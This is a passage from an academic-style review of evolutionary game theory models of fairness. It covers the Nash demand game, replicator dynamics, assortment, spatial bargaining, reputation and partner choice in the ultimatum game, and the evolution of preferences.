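| Greedy (2/3) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone demands half, everyone earns 1/2. A modest newcomer earns 1/3 and a greedy one earns nothing, so neither can spread, and demanding half is evolutionarily stable. No other single demand is stable, because greedy newcomers would outearn the residents of a modest population, and modest newcomers would outearn the residents of a greedy one, who all get nothing.

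Suppose a population starts with a third of each type. Modest players earn 1/3. Fair players also earn 1/3 on average, because two thirds of their partners let them have half. Greedy players earn only 2/9. The next generation is therefore 37.5 per cent modest, 37.5 per cent fair and 25 per cent greedy. With fewer greedy players around, fair players now earn 0.375, more than either other type. A generation later they make up 43 per cent of the population, and their share keeps growing until they are the whole population.

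### The greedy–modest trap

A population that starts with few fair players can fail to settle on equal shares. If one player in ten is fair and the rest are evenly split between modest and greedy, the fair players earn 0.275, the greedy 0.30 and the modest 0.33. Because the fair players earn the least, they gradually disappear, and the population settles at half greedy and half modest.

When half the players are modest and half are greedy, both types earn 1/3 on average. A modest player always gets 1/3, while a greedy player gets 2/3 from modest partners and nothing from greedy ones. If either type becomes slightly more common, it earns less than the other and declines. A rare fair player can't spread because she gets 1/2 from modest partners and nothing from greedy ones, for an average of only 1/4. Yet everyone is worse off than in the fair population, because on average a third of the cake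 is wasted. Two greedy players waste all of it, and two modest players leave a third unclaimed.

Fair players earn more than modest ones only when less than a third of the population is greedy. In the trap, half the population is greedy, so fair players earn less than modest ones and the trap persists.

How often populations fall into such traps depends on where they start. Alexander and Skyrms ran the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starting points in a finer version of the game, in which players divide ten dimes and can demand any whole number of them.

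| Where the population settled | Number of starting points |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| A mixture of 4s and 6s | 27,469 |
| A mixture of 3s and 7s | 8,801 |
| A mixture of 2s and 8s | 1,483 |
| A mixture of 1s and 9s | 38 |

Between 57 and 63 per cent of starting points led to equal division, depending on how finely players could divide the money. Most of the rest came close. About nine in ten of all populations ended either at equal division or at a mixture of players who demanded 4 and players who demanded 6.

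These figures are shares of starting points, and they are probabilities only if every starting point was equally likely. Nobody knows what people demanded before they had norms about how to divide things. Even on that assumption, nearly four in ten populations do not reach equal shares, which makes this a weak explanation for a habit that seems so natural.

The explanation for equal shares is stronger if people occasionally try a demand at random. Enough random demands at once can move a population out of some other stable pattern, but it takes far more to move it out of equal division. The economist Peyton Young proved that as random demands become rarer, the proportion of time the population spends at equal division approaches one.

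Alexander and Skyrms doubt that this result explains much, because the wait may be extremely long. In the mixture of 4s and 6s, a third of the population demands 6, and demanding 5 yields more than demanding 4 only once that share drops below a fifth. In a population of 10,000, 1,334 people who demand 6 must therefore switch to 5 at about the same time. If one person in a hundred experimented in each round, only about 33 of the 3,333 who demand 6 would try something new. But in a band of 30 people, about five would have to switch, which could plausibly happen by accident.

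### Meeting one's own kind

Skyrms's own remedy was to drop the assumption that partners meet at random. In his model, a player meets someone of her own type with probability e, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. This assortment helps fair players most, because they do better with their own type than the other two types do with theirs.

Assortment also changes the trap. Greedy players now collide with each other more often, so their numbers fall until they again earn 1/3. If m is the modest share of the population, a greedy player meets a modest one with probability (1 − e)m, and earns 2/3 when she does. Her average is 1/3 when

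(1 − e)m = 1/2

A rare fair player gets 1/2 whenever she meets her own kind, which has probability e, and 1/2 whenever she meets a modest player, which has probability (1 − e)m, or 1/2. Her average payoff is therefore

e/2 + 1/4

Fair players earn more than 1/3 once e exceeds 1/6, so they can invade the trap if slightly more than one encounter in six is reserved for a partner of the same type. At e = 0.2 they earn 0.35, and D'Arms and colleagues confirm in their own simulations that the trap virtually disappears at that level. Almost every mixed population then ends up demanding half.

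Skyrms claimed only that this was perhaps the beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice. Even that claim depends on whether individuals tend to meet others who use the same strategy. He pointed out that offspring tend to stay near their parents, so relatives with the same inherited strategy meet often. D'Arms and colleagues object that nobody has shown that people inherit a bargaining strategy. They also note that Skyrms wanted his account to cover learning and deliberate choice as well as genes. Children taught by the same parents may well make similar demands of each other. But someone who thinks about what to demand will not always copy the people around her, because among modest people she would do better to be greedy.

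People who can think about their demands can also think about which partners they want, and this depends on their type. Fair players want to find each other, greedy players have reason to avoid each other, and modest players have no reason to be choosy because they get 1/3 from anyone. When D'Arms and colleagues let only the fair players assort, at the same level of 0.2, the trap came back.

The algebra shows why. If greedy players no longer seek each other out, the trap stays at half greedy and half modest, and the rare fair player earns

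e/2 + (1 − e)/4 = 1/4 + e/4

At e = 0.2 this is 0.30, and fair players can invade only if e exceeds 1/3. Half the benefit of assortment in Skyrms's version therefore came from forcing greedy players to meet each other, which no greedy player would choose.

D'Arms and colleagues then let greedy players avoid each other as effectively as fair players found each other. About 67 per cent more starting points led to the trap than when only fair players assorted. Reducing players' payoffs to reflect the effort of finding the right partner added roughly another 13 per cent, because modest players don't have to search. Demanding half remains stable throughout, but these results undermine Skyrms's claim that the details of the process hardly matter.

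The same critics question whether the game resembles real life, since people who ask for too much between them don't usually have the cake taken away. Their best answer is that food may spoil while people argue over it, or that a fight may do more harm than the food is worth. But people who divide food in this way usually know each other and can choose their partners accordingly. If the model also applies to animals that hunt together, they should share their prey equally. D'Arms and colleagues suspect that lions do not, though they admit that their evidence comes from watching nature documentaries.

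The biological reading has a further problem, because Skyrms assumed that each offspring has one parent and makes the same demand as that parent. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* (2022) argues that the picture changes greatly once we consider the genetic basis of these dispositions. In a sexually reproducing species, offspring get genes from two parents and need not behave like either. This objection does not affect the cultural reading, in which people copy demands rather than inherit them.

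### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms found a way to produce assortment without assuming it. They placed 10,000 players on a 100 by 100 grid, where each interior player bargained over ten dimes with all eight neighbours. Every player then copied their most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than they had.

Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of trials. It failed only when fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players started out demanding half. It took about 16 generations on average, whereas the replicator dynamics took about 46 to settle.

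Unlike in Skyrms's earlier model, players here have fixed neighbours and copy the most successful one. To find out which difference mattered, Alexander and Skyrms gave each player a new random set of neighbours in every generation. Equal division then took over in only 68 to 70 per cent of trials. With fixed neighbours, the results barely changed when players could copy any more successful neighbour, with a probability that depended on success, instead of always copying the best one. Equal division therefore takes over more often because players keep the same neighbours.

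Equal sharing spreads because a patch of players who demand 5 grows at its edges. Players well inside the patch collect 5 from each of their eight neighbours, or 40 in all. A player who demands 6 just outside a straight edge has, at best, three neighbours who demand 5 and five who demand 4. She collects 6 from each of those five, for a total of 30. The players demanding 5 who face her collect at least 35, so nobody has a reason to copy her and the patch grows.

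A player who demands 9 and has five neighbours demanding 1 collects 45, more than the 40 earned inside the patch of equal sharers, so her neighbours copy her. But they then demand 9 of each other and get nothing, and within a couple of generations the patch is larger than before. A demand of 8 could at best tie with the patch's 40, so only the most extreme demand can shrink the patch, and only briefly.

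When Alexander and Skyrms started some populations with nobody demanding 5, these settled into a mixture of demands for 4 and 6. If occasional random experiments then produced even a very small clump of players demanding 5, the clump grew until it filled the grid. A few switches in one place are enough, so the population doesn't need the long wait for 1,334 simultaneous switches.

The neighbour model answers one of the objections that D'Arms and colleagues had raised the year before. It doesn't need to assume that similar players tend to meet, because players who copy their neighbours come to resemble them. It doesn't answer the objection about choice, because greedy players on the grid cannot avoid each other and everyone copies successful neighbours instead of working out the best reply. The model is persuasive for small settled communities whose members pick up customs from their neighbours,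 but much less so for people who can choose whom to deal with.

### Populations with visible groups

In all of these models, players cannot tell in advance what sort of partner they face, so they make the same demand of everyone. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) reviews what happens when players belong to visible groups and can make different demands of different groups.

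Suppose a population is split into a green group and a yellow group, and people learn from others of their own colour. Equal division is the likely result within each group, where the situation is the one Skyrms studied. Between the groups, there are three stable outcomes: everyone demands half, greens demand the larger share and yellows accept the smaller, or the reverse.

The two unequal outcomes avoid the waste of the greedy–modest trap. In a single population, greedy players sometimes meet each other and waste the cake, which gives equal division its advantage. But if every green demands 2/3 from every yellow and every yellow demands 1/3 from every green, their demands always fit. A yellow who demands half gets nothing, and a green who demands half gives up a sixth of the cake, so neither can gain by changing alone. Dealing mostly with one's own group doesn't help either, because it makes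 encounters between the groups rarer without changing what happens in them.

Selection can therefore favour a colour that means nothing in itself once people use it to decide who gets more. In an early model by Axtell, Epstein and Young (2001), players remembered what earlier partners had demanded and chose the best reply to that record. Two groups reached equal division most often, but they also regularly reached each of the unequal outcomes. O'Connor goes further, arguing that unequal outcomes are highly probable under many reasonable conditions. Both findings can hold if the probability of an unequal outcome depends on how different the groups are, as other models suggest.

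Power strongly affects which shares a population settles on. In a model by Bruner and O'Connor (2018), one group has a better disagreement point, meaning that its members lose less when a bargain fails. This makes them slower to learn to make low demands, so the other group usually gives way first. LaCroix and O'Connor (2020) found that a whole group can benefit even if only some of its members are powerful, because people who learn to make low demands when bargaining with the powerful members do the same with everyone who looks like them. In another of O'Connor's models, the winners' extra income improves their disagreement point, and one group always ends up with a lasting advantage.

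Even a group's size can affect the share it gets. Members of a minority meet the majority more often than the majority meets them, so they learn faster how to deal with it. Bruner (2017) showed that they often learn to make safe, low demands, which the majority then learns to exploit. But if high demands yield more on average, the minority can gain the advantage because it learns to make them first.

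Unequal conventions depend on people being unable to change groups. In models by Popa and colleagues (2021), people who can change their colour leave the disadvantaged group, which turns the two groups back into a single population. Inequality is also less likely when people often mistake each other's colour. Otherwise, according to O'Connor, inequality requires only that people recognise social categories, treat members of different categories differently, and learn to do what benefits them.

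The earlier results therefore make equal division likely among people who see each other as interchangeable, as participants in anonymous experiments usually do. Equal division is much less certain between men and women, or between castes, and the process that produces equality within a group can keep two groups unequal indefinitely.

### Binmore's theory of fairness norms

The players in these models don't consider fairness when they choose. They inherit their demands, copy them or work out which demands benefit them most. In Binmore's theory, by contrast, people use fairness norms to select among the stable and efficient equilibria of social life, which he treats as a repeated "game of life". According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, he expects efficient conventions to predominate because of cultural transmission and competition between groups.

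Binmore says people make the selection by imagining a bargain in which nobody knows who they will be afterwards. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it the original position. *The evolution of fairness norms* (Seabright, 2006), an essay on Binmore's book *Natural Justice*, describes two conditions Binmore attaches to it. When people imagine being someone else, they must imagine having that person's preferences. The agreement must also hold once people know who they are, so those who do badly must have no incentive to walk away.

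The second condition matters because ignorance alone doesn't lead to equal shares. Someone who doesn't know which share she will get can expect an average of 5 units from either an 8–2 or a 5–5 division, so she has no reason to prefer one if she cares only about the average. But whoever gets 2 may refuse to honour the deal, whereas a 5–5 division leaves both people in the same position. A hungry person has another reason to prefer 5–5, because going short hurts her more than a surplus helps her.

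Binmore's account of the origin of fairness also involves hunger. *A model of the evolution of equitable offers in n-person dictator games* cites his argument about vampire bats, which starve quickly if they don't feed and share blood with others. He sees the sharing as an implicit insurance contract, and human fairness may have grown out of similar arrangements with the help of cultural evolution. An insurance contract resembles the original position because the parties don't yet know who will be lucky and who will need help.

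According to Seabright, Binmore thinks that humans inherit a general habit of reasoning this way, while the content of their rules evolves culturally, much as people inherit a capacity for language but not French in particular. Binmore also believes that hunter-gatherers shared material goods fairly equally. Seabright remarks that later farming societies had very unequal ideas of justice, and that the theory has no entirely clear explanation for this. He suggests that many of these societies relied on slaves, who could not walk away. This fits the models of power that O'Connor reviews, in which a group that would do badly without an agreement tends to get less.

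Seabright's main objection to Binmore's theory is that it leaves fairness intuitions with no function. Binmore assumes that people care only about themselves and their relatives, and cooperate with others to avoid punishment. For this to work, people in hunter-gatherer societies must have watched each other closely. But then they could have settled each division by bargaining from their relative strengths. Anyone who imagined being in someone else's position would have lost out to rivals who simply pursued their own interests.

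If people did not watch each other closely, a sense of fairness could have helped them coordinate when they couldn't bargain face to face. But selfish people would then have cheated whenever they were alone. Seabright's example is a forager who finds honey, eats some and hides the rest. He thinks it improbable that people watched each other enough to punish cheats but too little to bargain over the rules. Selfish people punish cheats only if they fear being punished for failing to, so punishment needs constant watching, while agreeing on rules needs only an occasional meeting.

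The first half of this argument seems weaker than the second. Bargaining takes time and can fail even when everyone is in full view, and two greedy players who meet in Skyrms's model get nothing. A shared idea of what is fair could therefore benefit even people who watch each other perfectly, by sparing them haggling and fights. But this would give a selfish person a reason only to expect a fair division and ask for one, not to respect it when nobody could punish her.

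Seabright thinks that people respected equal divisions because they had come to care about more than themselves and their relatives. They reciprocated even when doing so was against their own interest, so they kept agreements that surveillance alone could not enforce. Thinking about when to repay could then have led to a theory of justice. If you fed me when I was hungry, I help you most by feeding you when you are hungry, and to know when that is, I have to imagine being in your place.

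## How can refusing an unfair offer pay?

In a single ultimatum game, a responder who refuses a positive offer always earns less than by accepting it. Yet responders in Western industrialised societies refuse offers of less than a fifth of the sum about half the time, according to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*. Selection should eliminate this habit, because someone who accepts everything earns just as much from good offers and a little more from bad ones. If the habit survives, either refusing brings some benefit that the single game leaves out, or selection is too weak to remove it.

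### Why a population of refusers unravels

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, describe each player by two numbers, the share p she offers as proposer and the smallest share q she accepts as responder. Players take both roles equally often.

Suppose there are only two possible offers, high and low, and everyone makes high offers and refuses low ones. A newcomer who makes high offers but accepts anything earns exactly as much as the others, because nobody makes low offers. Such tolerant players can therefore become common by chance. Once they are common, a player who makes low offers often has them accepted and earns more than anyone else, so low offers spread. The population ends up making low offers and accepting them. In simulations that allowed every possible offer, both p and q fell close to zero.

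Selection thus fails to protect fairness at one particular point, which is that tolerating low offers costs nothing while everyone is fair.

### A reputation for refusing

Nowak and colleagues next let proposers sometimes learn which offers a responder has accepted from other people. A proposer who learns this offers his usual share or the lowest share he knows the responder has accepted, whichever is smaller. Accepting a low offer now hurts the responder, because it leads to more low offers.

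Suppose a responder meets ten proposers, each with 1 unit to divide. Eight will offer as much as half, while the other two never offer more than 0.1. All ten know the lowest share she has accepted before.

| Lowest share she accepts | From the eight willing proposers | From the two stingy ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 0 (she refuses) | 3.2 |

The stricter responder loses 0.2 by refusing the stingy proposers and gains 2.4 from the willing ones. If no proposer knew anything about either responder, the willing ones would offer both of them half, and the tolerant responder would earn more, 4.2 to 4.0. The two break even when one in twelve of the willing proposers knows how they respond, and the stricter one earns more when that share is higher.

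But the stricter responder also needs enough proposers willing to give more. If only two of the ten were willing, she would earn 0.8 and the tolerant responder would still earn 1.0. Nowak and colleagues likewise found, in their game with two offers, that when proposers have some information about responders, a population can settle on either high or low offers, depending on where it starts.

In their full simulation, 100 players each played about 50 games per generation in each role. As more players learned of each accepted deal, offers and thresholds rose from near zero to almost half. In *Reward and punishment*, Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001) reached a similar conclusion about punishment in general, which includes refusing an offer. Punishment alone did not produce fair behaviour in their simplified games, but reputation could.

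The model is less convincing about why offers stop at half. Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies in which p + q is at most 1, so a player never keeps less as proposer than she demands as responder. For players to accept each other's offers, p must also be at least q. Together, these conditions prevent q from exceeding one half, regardless of selection.

Without the first condition, good information about responders can push offers towards the whole sum, as Nowak and colleagues acknowledge in a note. If a proposer knows that the responder refuses anything below 0.9, he does better to offer 0.9 and keep 0.1 than to offer less and get nothing. *Fairness and commitment* (Skyrms, 2014) makes the same point about a responder who can commit to a minimum and announce it before the game, which makes her the one giving the ultimatum.

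Nowak and colleagues defend their condition by saying people don't regard proposing as a worse role than responding. Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, call this unsubstantiated, and their objection seems right. Reputation explains why refusing low offers can benefit a responder, but the model ruled out demands above half from the start.

### Refusals that survive by chance

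A refusal cannot improve a player's reputation if nobody hears about it. *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) therefore leaves reputation out of its model and adds chance to how strategies spread. Successful players are more likely to pass on their strategies, but less successful ones sometimes do so too, perhaps because the ultimatum game is only a small part of life or because people misjudge whom to imitate. Players also occasionally adopt a strategy at random.

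When success made almost no difference, offers and thresholds both averaged about half, because random strategies average half. When success made a large difference, both averages fell towards zero. For various settings in between, the average offer was between 30 and 50 per cent and the average threshold between 20 and 35 per cent, much as in experiments with people.

Rand and colleagues found that the most common strategy, and not just the average, was fair over much of this range. They argue that chance was therefore not merely pulling the average up from zero, since pure chance would have made all strategies equally common.

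They explain the result by comparing two strategies at a time. Suppose one player offers and demands 0.4, and another offers and demands 0.1. When the fairer player proposes, the stingier one accepts, so the fairer player gets 0.6 and the stingier one 0.4. When the stingier player proposes, the fairer one refuses, giving up 0.1 and depriving the stingier player of 0.9. Over the two games, the fairer player earns more, 0.6 to 0.4.

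Each player also meets others who use her own strategy, and over two such games she earns 1. In a population divided equally between the two strategies, the fairer players average 0.8 and the stingier ones 0.7. The fairer strategy does better when more than 40 per cent of the population uses it. Below that level it does worse, so it needs luck to become common.

The same reasoning shows which strategy does best when random changes are rare. If a player offers and demands x, and her opponent's number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, she earns on average 2x − 3x² more than her opponent. This difference is largest when x is one third. A higher x beats more opponents, but by a smaller margin.

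If random changes are very common, the best strategy is to offer half and accept anything. A responder with a random threshold accepts an offer of p with probability p, so the proposer earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at one half. Refusing has no advantage. Between the two extremes, selection favours some of each behaviour. In a population of 100 players where selection is very weak and one newcomer in fifty adopts a random strategy, the most common strategy is to offer 37.5 per cent and refuse anything below 25 per cent.

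Rand and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which 140 people played for 40 cents. Participants who found it harder to tell who was successful in their daily lives made higher offers and higher demands, as the model predicts if weak selection shaped their habits. Those who considered first impressions less accurate made higher offers but not higher demands, which matches the prediction for frequent random changes in strategy. This support is rather weak, since an opinion about first impressions is a loose measure of how often people make such changes.

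The explanation also works only if selection is weak. If survival often depended on how food was divided, the model would predict low offers and few refusals.

*Rational Constraints and the Evolution of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game* (Tomlin, 2015) describes a related model in which each player has a separate probability of accepting each of eleven possible offers. When these probabilities evolved independently, the most common offer fell to 10 per cent, the smallest above zero. When Tomlin required players to accept a larger offer at least as readily as a smaller one, the most common offers were 30 to 40 per cent, even in populations that began by offering and accepting the minimum.

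Proposers in the second version learned to avoid very low offers because responders often refused them. Such offers became so rare that responders had little to gain from becoming more willing to accept them. A responder who refused a low offer still got nothing, but she lost so little by refusing that selection did not eliminate the behavior.

### Harming a rival

A refusal can pay even in a single game if success depends on doing better than a few rivals. Suppose N players compete with each other, and a responder receives an offer of s out of 1. Accepting gives her s and gives the proposer 1 − s, which raises the average of her N − 1 rivals by (1 − s)/(N − 1). She falls behind that average if

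s < (1 − s)/(N − 1), or s < 1/N

The responder should therefore refuse anything below half in a group of two, but only offers below a tenth in a group of ten. Nowak and colleagues cite this result to show that rivalry can explain refusals only in very small groups. Debove and colleagues mention a later model by Forber and Smead (2014), in which spiteful players produce some fairness if they tend to meet players unlike themselves. The harm they do then falls mostly on competing strategies.

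Meeting the same neighbours can also help fair strategies evolve, as it does in the Nash demand game. In *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*, Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015) placed separate populations of proposers and responders on a grid. Weak selection favoured fair strategies whether or not interactions were local. Under stronger selection, local interaction made the strategies fairer.

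### Leaving for another partner

The responder in an ultimatum game can't switch to another partner, but people who can choose whom to work with may refuse a bad deal and look for a better one. Biologists call the resulting selection "partner choice". An agent's outside option is what she could get by leaving, and its value determines which offers she should refuse.

Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard used this idea in a 2011 model that Debove and colleagues describe. A responder who refuses an offer goes back to looking for a partner, and chance decides who will propose in her next encounter. Suppose everyone offers x out of 1. In her next encounter she has an even chance of being the responder, who gets x, and of being the proposer, who keeps 1 − x. Her expected payoff is

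½x + ½(1 − x) = ½

The x cancels out, so she can expect half even if every proposer in the population is stingy. If she loses nothing by waiting, she should refuse anything less than half. The proposer can also expect half elsewhere, so he has no reason to offer more, and only an equal split satisfies both.

If finding another partner takes time, the responder should accept less. She should accept as little as 0.45 when waiting reduces the value of her next encounter by a tenth. If waiting makes that encounter worthless, she should accept any offer, as in the ordinary ultimatum game.

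### When one partner is always stronger

The argument assumes that everyone has the same chance of proposing next time. Debove and colleagues call this assumption "highly debatable". If the stronger individual usually decides how to divide the gains, a weak individual cannot expect to get a turn to propose, because someone who is strong today will be strong tomorrow.

They tested what happens when strength is fixed for life and the stronger partner always proposes. When changing partners was easy, strong proposers still evolved to offer weak responders nearly half. This held even when only 5 per cent of the population was weak, and nearly equal divisions also evolved in populations as small as 50. When changing partners was very hard, strong individuals offered the weak very little.

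Weak individuals do so well because they can wait for each other. Two weak individuals are equally likely to propose, so each can expect half from their encounter. A strong proposer has to match this if weak individuals lose little enough by waiting.

The cost of waiting matters more when weak partners are rare. Let w be the weak share of the population, and let d be the fraction of the next encounter's value that remains after waiting. If s is the offer that strong individuals make to weak ones, a weak individual's average payoff from an encounter is w/2 + (1 − w)s. She accepts a strong proposer's offer if it is at least d times this average. The lowest offer she accepts is therefore

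s = (dw/2) / (1 − d(1 − w))

| Value lost by waiting | Offer when half the population is weak | Offer when 5 per cent is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 10 per cent | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 50 per cent | 0.17 | 0.02 |

So when few partners are weak, unequal partners divide the value almost equally only if they lose very little of it by waiting. Losing a tenth of the value is enough to reduce the offer to about a sixth of the total.

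Debove and colleagues also assume that strong individuals cannot stop weak ones from working with each other. If the strong could do that, or force others to work with them, fairness would not evolve. Debove and colleagues think this would usually be impractical, because guarding partners takes time that the strong could spend producing something. But people have often done it, and Debove and colleagues suggest that differences in how easily people can change partners may help explain slavery, despotism and monopoly. Partner choice therefore predicts that those without good alternatives will receive less, as in O'Connor's models of powerful groups.

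The model may also help explain why other animals share less equally. Debove and colleagues suggest that two physically weak humans can often produce as much together as a weak and a strong one can, so weak humans have less need for a strong partner. In many other species, a strong partner provides protection, territory or food that two weak individuals could not get on their own.

### How contributions can determine shares

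So far strength has affected only who proposes, not how much the partners produce. If some people produce more than others, the more productive ones also have better alternatives, which may explain why equity allows unequal shares.

*On the evolutionary origins of equity* reports simulations with 500 individuals. On average, half of them produce 1 unit when they cooperate and half produce 2. Productivity is assigned at random at birth, but individuals inherit how much they offer to each type of partner and the smallest share they accept from each. The simulations begin with individuals who offer nothing and accept anything.

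When finding new partners was easy, shares evolved to match contributions. Less productive individuals gave 66 per cent of the joint product to more productive partners, who gave them 33 per cent. Partners with the same productivity divided it equally.

Their outside options explain these numbers. Two highly productive partners produce 4 units and get 2 each. Two less productive partners produce 2 and get 1 each. A mixed pair produces 3. The more productive partner must get 2 to do as well as she would with someone like herself, and the less productive partner must get 1 for the same reason. These shares add up to exactly 3 units.

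The partners' requirements add up to exactly what they produce because the simulations add their contributions together. If the two instead had complementary skills and produced 4 units together, their outside options would still be worth 2 and 1, but both would gain from any division that gave the first partner between 2 and 3. The outside options would limit the possible divisions but wouldn't determine which one is fair.

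The proportional result did hold in two other versions of the model. In one, individuals contributed different amounts of time. In the other, productivity could take any value from 1 to 2, and small neural networks set the offers and demands. Each network received both partners' productivities and produced a share, and selection changed the strengths of its connections. The evolved demands were proportional to contributions, although nobody had built that rule into the networks.

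When partners were hard to find, proportional shares did not evolve, and proposers who had produced less than their partners still kept most of the product. The simulations also assume that everyone knows how potential partners divide things, and that anyone can meet anyone else. Hunter-gatherers live in camps and families, which may limit their choice of partner. They also share meat in ways that don't seem proportional to effort. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* suggests that good hunters may receive their reward later, for instance by becoming more central in their social networks. That is possible, but the theory is harder to test if rewards can come at any time and in any form.

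Debove, André and Baumard note in *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015) that people who compete to be chosen as partners in experiments become either too generous or too selfish. In their simulations, however, selection works against excessive generosity as well as stinginess, because an individual who gives a partner more than the partner could get elsewhere ends up with less than she could have got elsewhere herself.

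People seem to look for fairness in a partner. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) let participants choose whose recipient they would be in the next game: a rich dictator who had given away 20 per cent of $2.50 or a poor one who had given away half of $0.50. When the dictators' wealth was unlikely to change, 57 per cent of those with a preference chose the poor but fair partner, though they could expect only $0.35 from him and $0.46 from the other. That majority was small enough to be due to chance. When the dictators were equally likely to swap wealth or keep it, the fair partner offered the better expected payoff, and 86 per cent chose him.

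Fairness in the first game was useful information, since 268 of the 298 dictators gave the same proportion in the second. But fairness doesn't always outweigh other qualities. *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* reports that children preferred unfair partners when the fair ones were inefficient.

DeScioli (2013) raises a more basic objection to explaining fairness by outside options. If a fair share is whatever someone could get elsewhere, supply and demand should determine what people consider fair. Yet people often regard prices in competitive markets as unfair. If one driver can take a stranded traveller home and a hundred travellers want the seat, a very high fare would be fair on this account, but many people would call it extortion. Defenders of partner choice could reply that our sense of fairness reflects the alternatives people usually had in the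 past, not those they have today. They would need independent evidence of what those alternatives were.

### Anonymous refusals and unequal contributions

A good explanation should account both for refusals in one-shot anonymous games and for people's acceptance of unequal shares when contributions differ.

| Explanation | One-shot anonymous refusals | Shares proportional to contributions |
|---|---|---|
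| Reputation | Only if people carry the habit over from public dealings | No |
| Chance | Yes, if selection is weak | Not in the existing models |
| Rivalry or spite | Yes, mainly in very small groups | No |
| Partner choice | Only if people carry the habit over from dealings where they could leave | Yes, if changing partners is cheap |

A lazy partner can benefit as much as a hard-working one from being known to demand two thirds, so reputation does not lead to shares proportional to contribution. In the models of chance and rivalry, the sum to be divided is given at the start, so nobody has contributed more than anyone else. Someone could add production to these models, but they would still need to explain why thresholds would follow contributions.

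Partner choice also fits the finding by Falk and colleagues that responders judge an offer by what else the proposer could have offered. Someone choosing a partner has reason to consider the alternatives, because a proposer who passed over an even split is a worse prospect than one who made the same offer when his only other option was less generous. The existing simulations haven't produced this result because they don't include judgements of intention, but the fit is a reason to add them.

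Partner choice, like reputation, has difficulty explaining anonymous refusals. A laboratory responder who refuses 2 units can't go to another proposer. If her disposition to refuse evolved through partner choice, she must be applying it where it only loses her money, and selection must have left her unable or unwilling to make an exception.

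## Why would evolution produce a preference and not just a habit?

A responder who refuses 2 units out of 10 may be following a fixed rule, such as never accepting less than a third, that served her well in other dealings. Selection can act directly on such rules, as it does in the models described so far. But Alger (2022) points out in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that if selection always worked this way, people would have an automatic strategy for each of the many kinds of encounter in their lives. Instead, they seem to work out what situation they are in and then choose what they prefer. A theory of intrinsic fairness has to explain why selection would give people a preference for fairness when a fixed rule might produce the same behavior.

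### How selection acts on preferences

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach to studying this question in 1992. The modeller picks a game and a few types of player who differ only in their preferences. She works out how each pair of types will play if both players act on their preferences, and records each player's material payoff, regardless of how satisfied the player is with the outcome. She then treats the types as strategies, so that types with above-average material payoffs become more common.

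A type that makes worse choices than the selfish type can still earn more if other players treat it better because of its type. Selection can then favour it, even though only the selfish type tries to maximise the payoff that selection acts on.

### Preferences as commitments

The economist Robert Frank saw a visible preference as a kind of commitment. If people can see that you would rather lose money than be cheated, they have a reason not to cheat you, and you may never have to lose the money.

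Alger illustrates this with two people who fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort x and the other effort y, the first gets (10 − y/2)x − x², so each does worse when the other fishes more. A selfish fisher tries to maximize her own payoff, while a spiteful one tries to maximize her own payoff minus half of the other's. Each can see which type the other is.

| Pair | Efforts | Material payoffs |
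|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 4 and 4 | 16 each |
| Selfish and spiteful | 3.87 and 4.52 | 15.0 and 16.02 |
| Spiteful and spiteful | 4.44 and 4.44 | 14.8 each |

The selfish fisher knows that her spiteful neighbour will fish hard, so she fishes a little less. That leaves the spiteful fisher with slightly more than 16, so spite can invade a selfish population. If the selfish fisher could not tell a spiteful neighbour from a selfish one, she would keep fishing at 4. The spiteful fisher would then choose 4.5 and earn 15.75, less than the 16 she would earn by being selfish.

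This much spite can't take over completely, because a selfish fisher among spiteful ones earns 15.0 while they earn 14.8. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, discusses the same game and gives the stable weight on the other player's payoff as k/(2 − k), where k measures how much one player's effort helps the other. In the lake, k is −1/2, so the stable weight is −0.2, which is a milder spite. If effort helps the other player, k is positive and altruism evolves instead.

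Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, extend the point to almost every game. According to Alger, their result means that when players can see each other's preferences, some other preference can invade a population of players who care only about their own material payoff. This undermines the idea that evolution must produce selfish people, but it doesn't specifically support fairness, because the preference that invades depends on the game.

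In the ultimatum game, that preference can be for fairness. If a selfish proposer sees that a responder will refuse anything below a third, he offers her a third, but he offers a selfish responder next to nothing. Torsell reports that Güth and Yaari showed that types who refuse small offers and make fairly large ones can outcompete selfish types, but only if players can observe each other's type. But someone who looks easily offended and would accept anything would get the same good offers, and if there were many such people, proposers would stop believing the signal.

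Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler (1999) relaxed the requirement. In their simplified ultimatum game, a preference for punishing low offers can persist when players know only how common each type is. Suppose, for example, that a proposer can offer either 2 or 5 out of 10, and a fraction q of responders refuse 2. Offering 2 earns the proposer 8(1 − q) on average and offering 5 earns 5, so he offers 5 if more than three eighths of responders would refuse 2. Nobody then makes low offers, so refusers earn the same as tolerant responders. Because refusers have no advantage, chance could still erode the preference in this example, as it did in the model by Nowak and colleagues.

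### Learning to divide ten units

Players in Torsell's model don't need to know anything about types. They play a Nash demand game in which each demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5 out of 10. A selfish player values an outcome at the amount she receives. A fair-minded player subtracts from that amount a quarter of the gap between the two shares, whoever is ahead. For her, a 7.5–2.5 division is worth 6.25 if she gets the larger share and 1.25 if she gets the smaller. The Fehr–Schmidt function is more flexible, since it can represent people who mind being behind more than being ahead.

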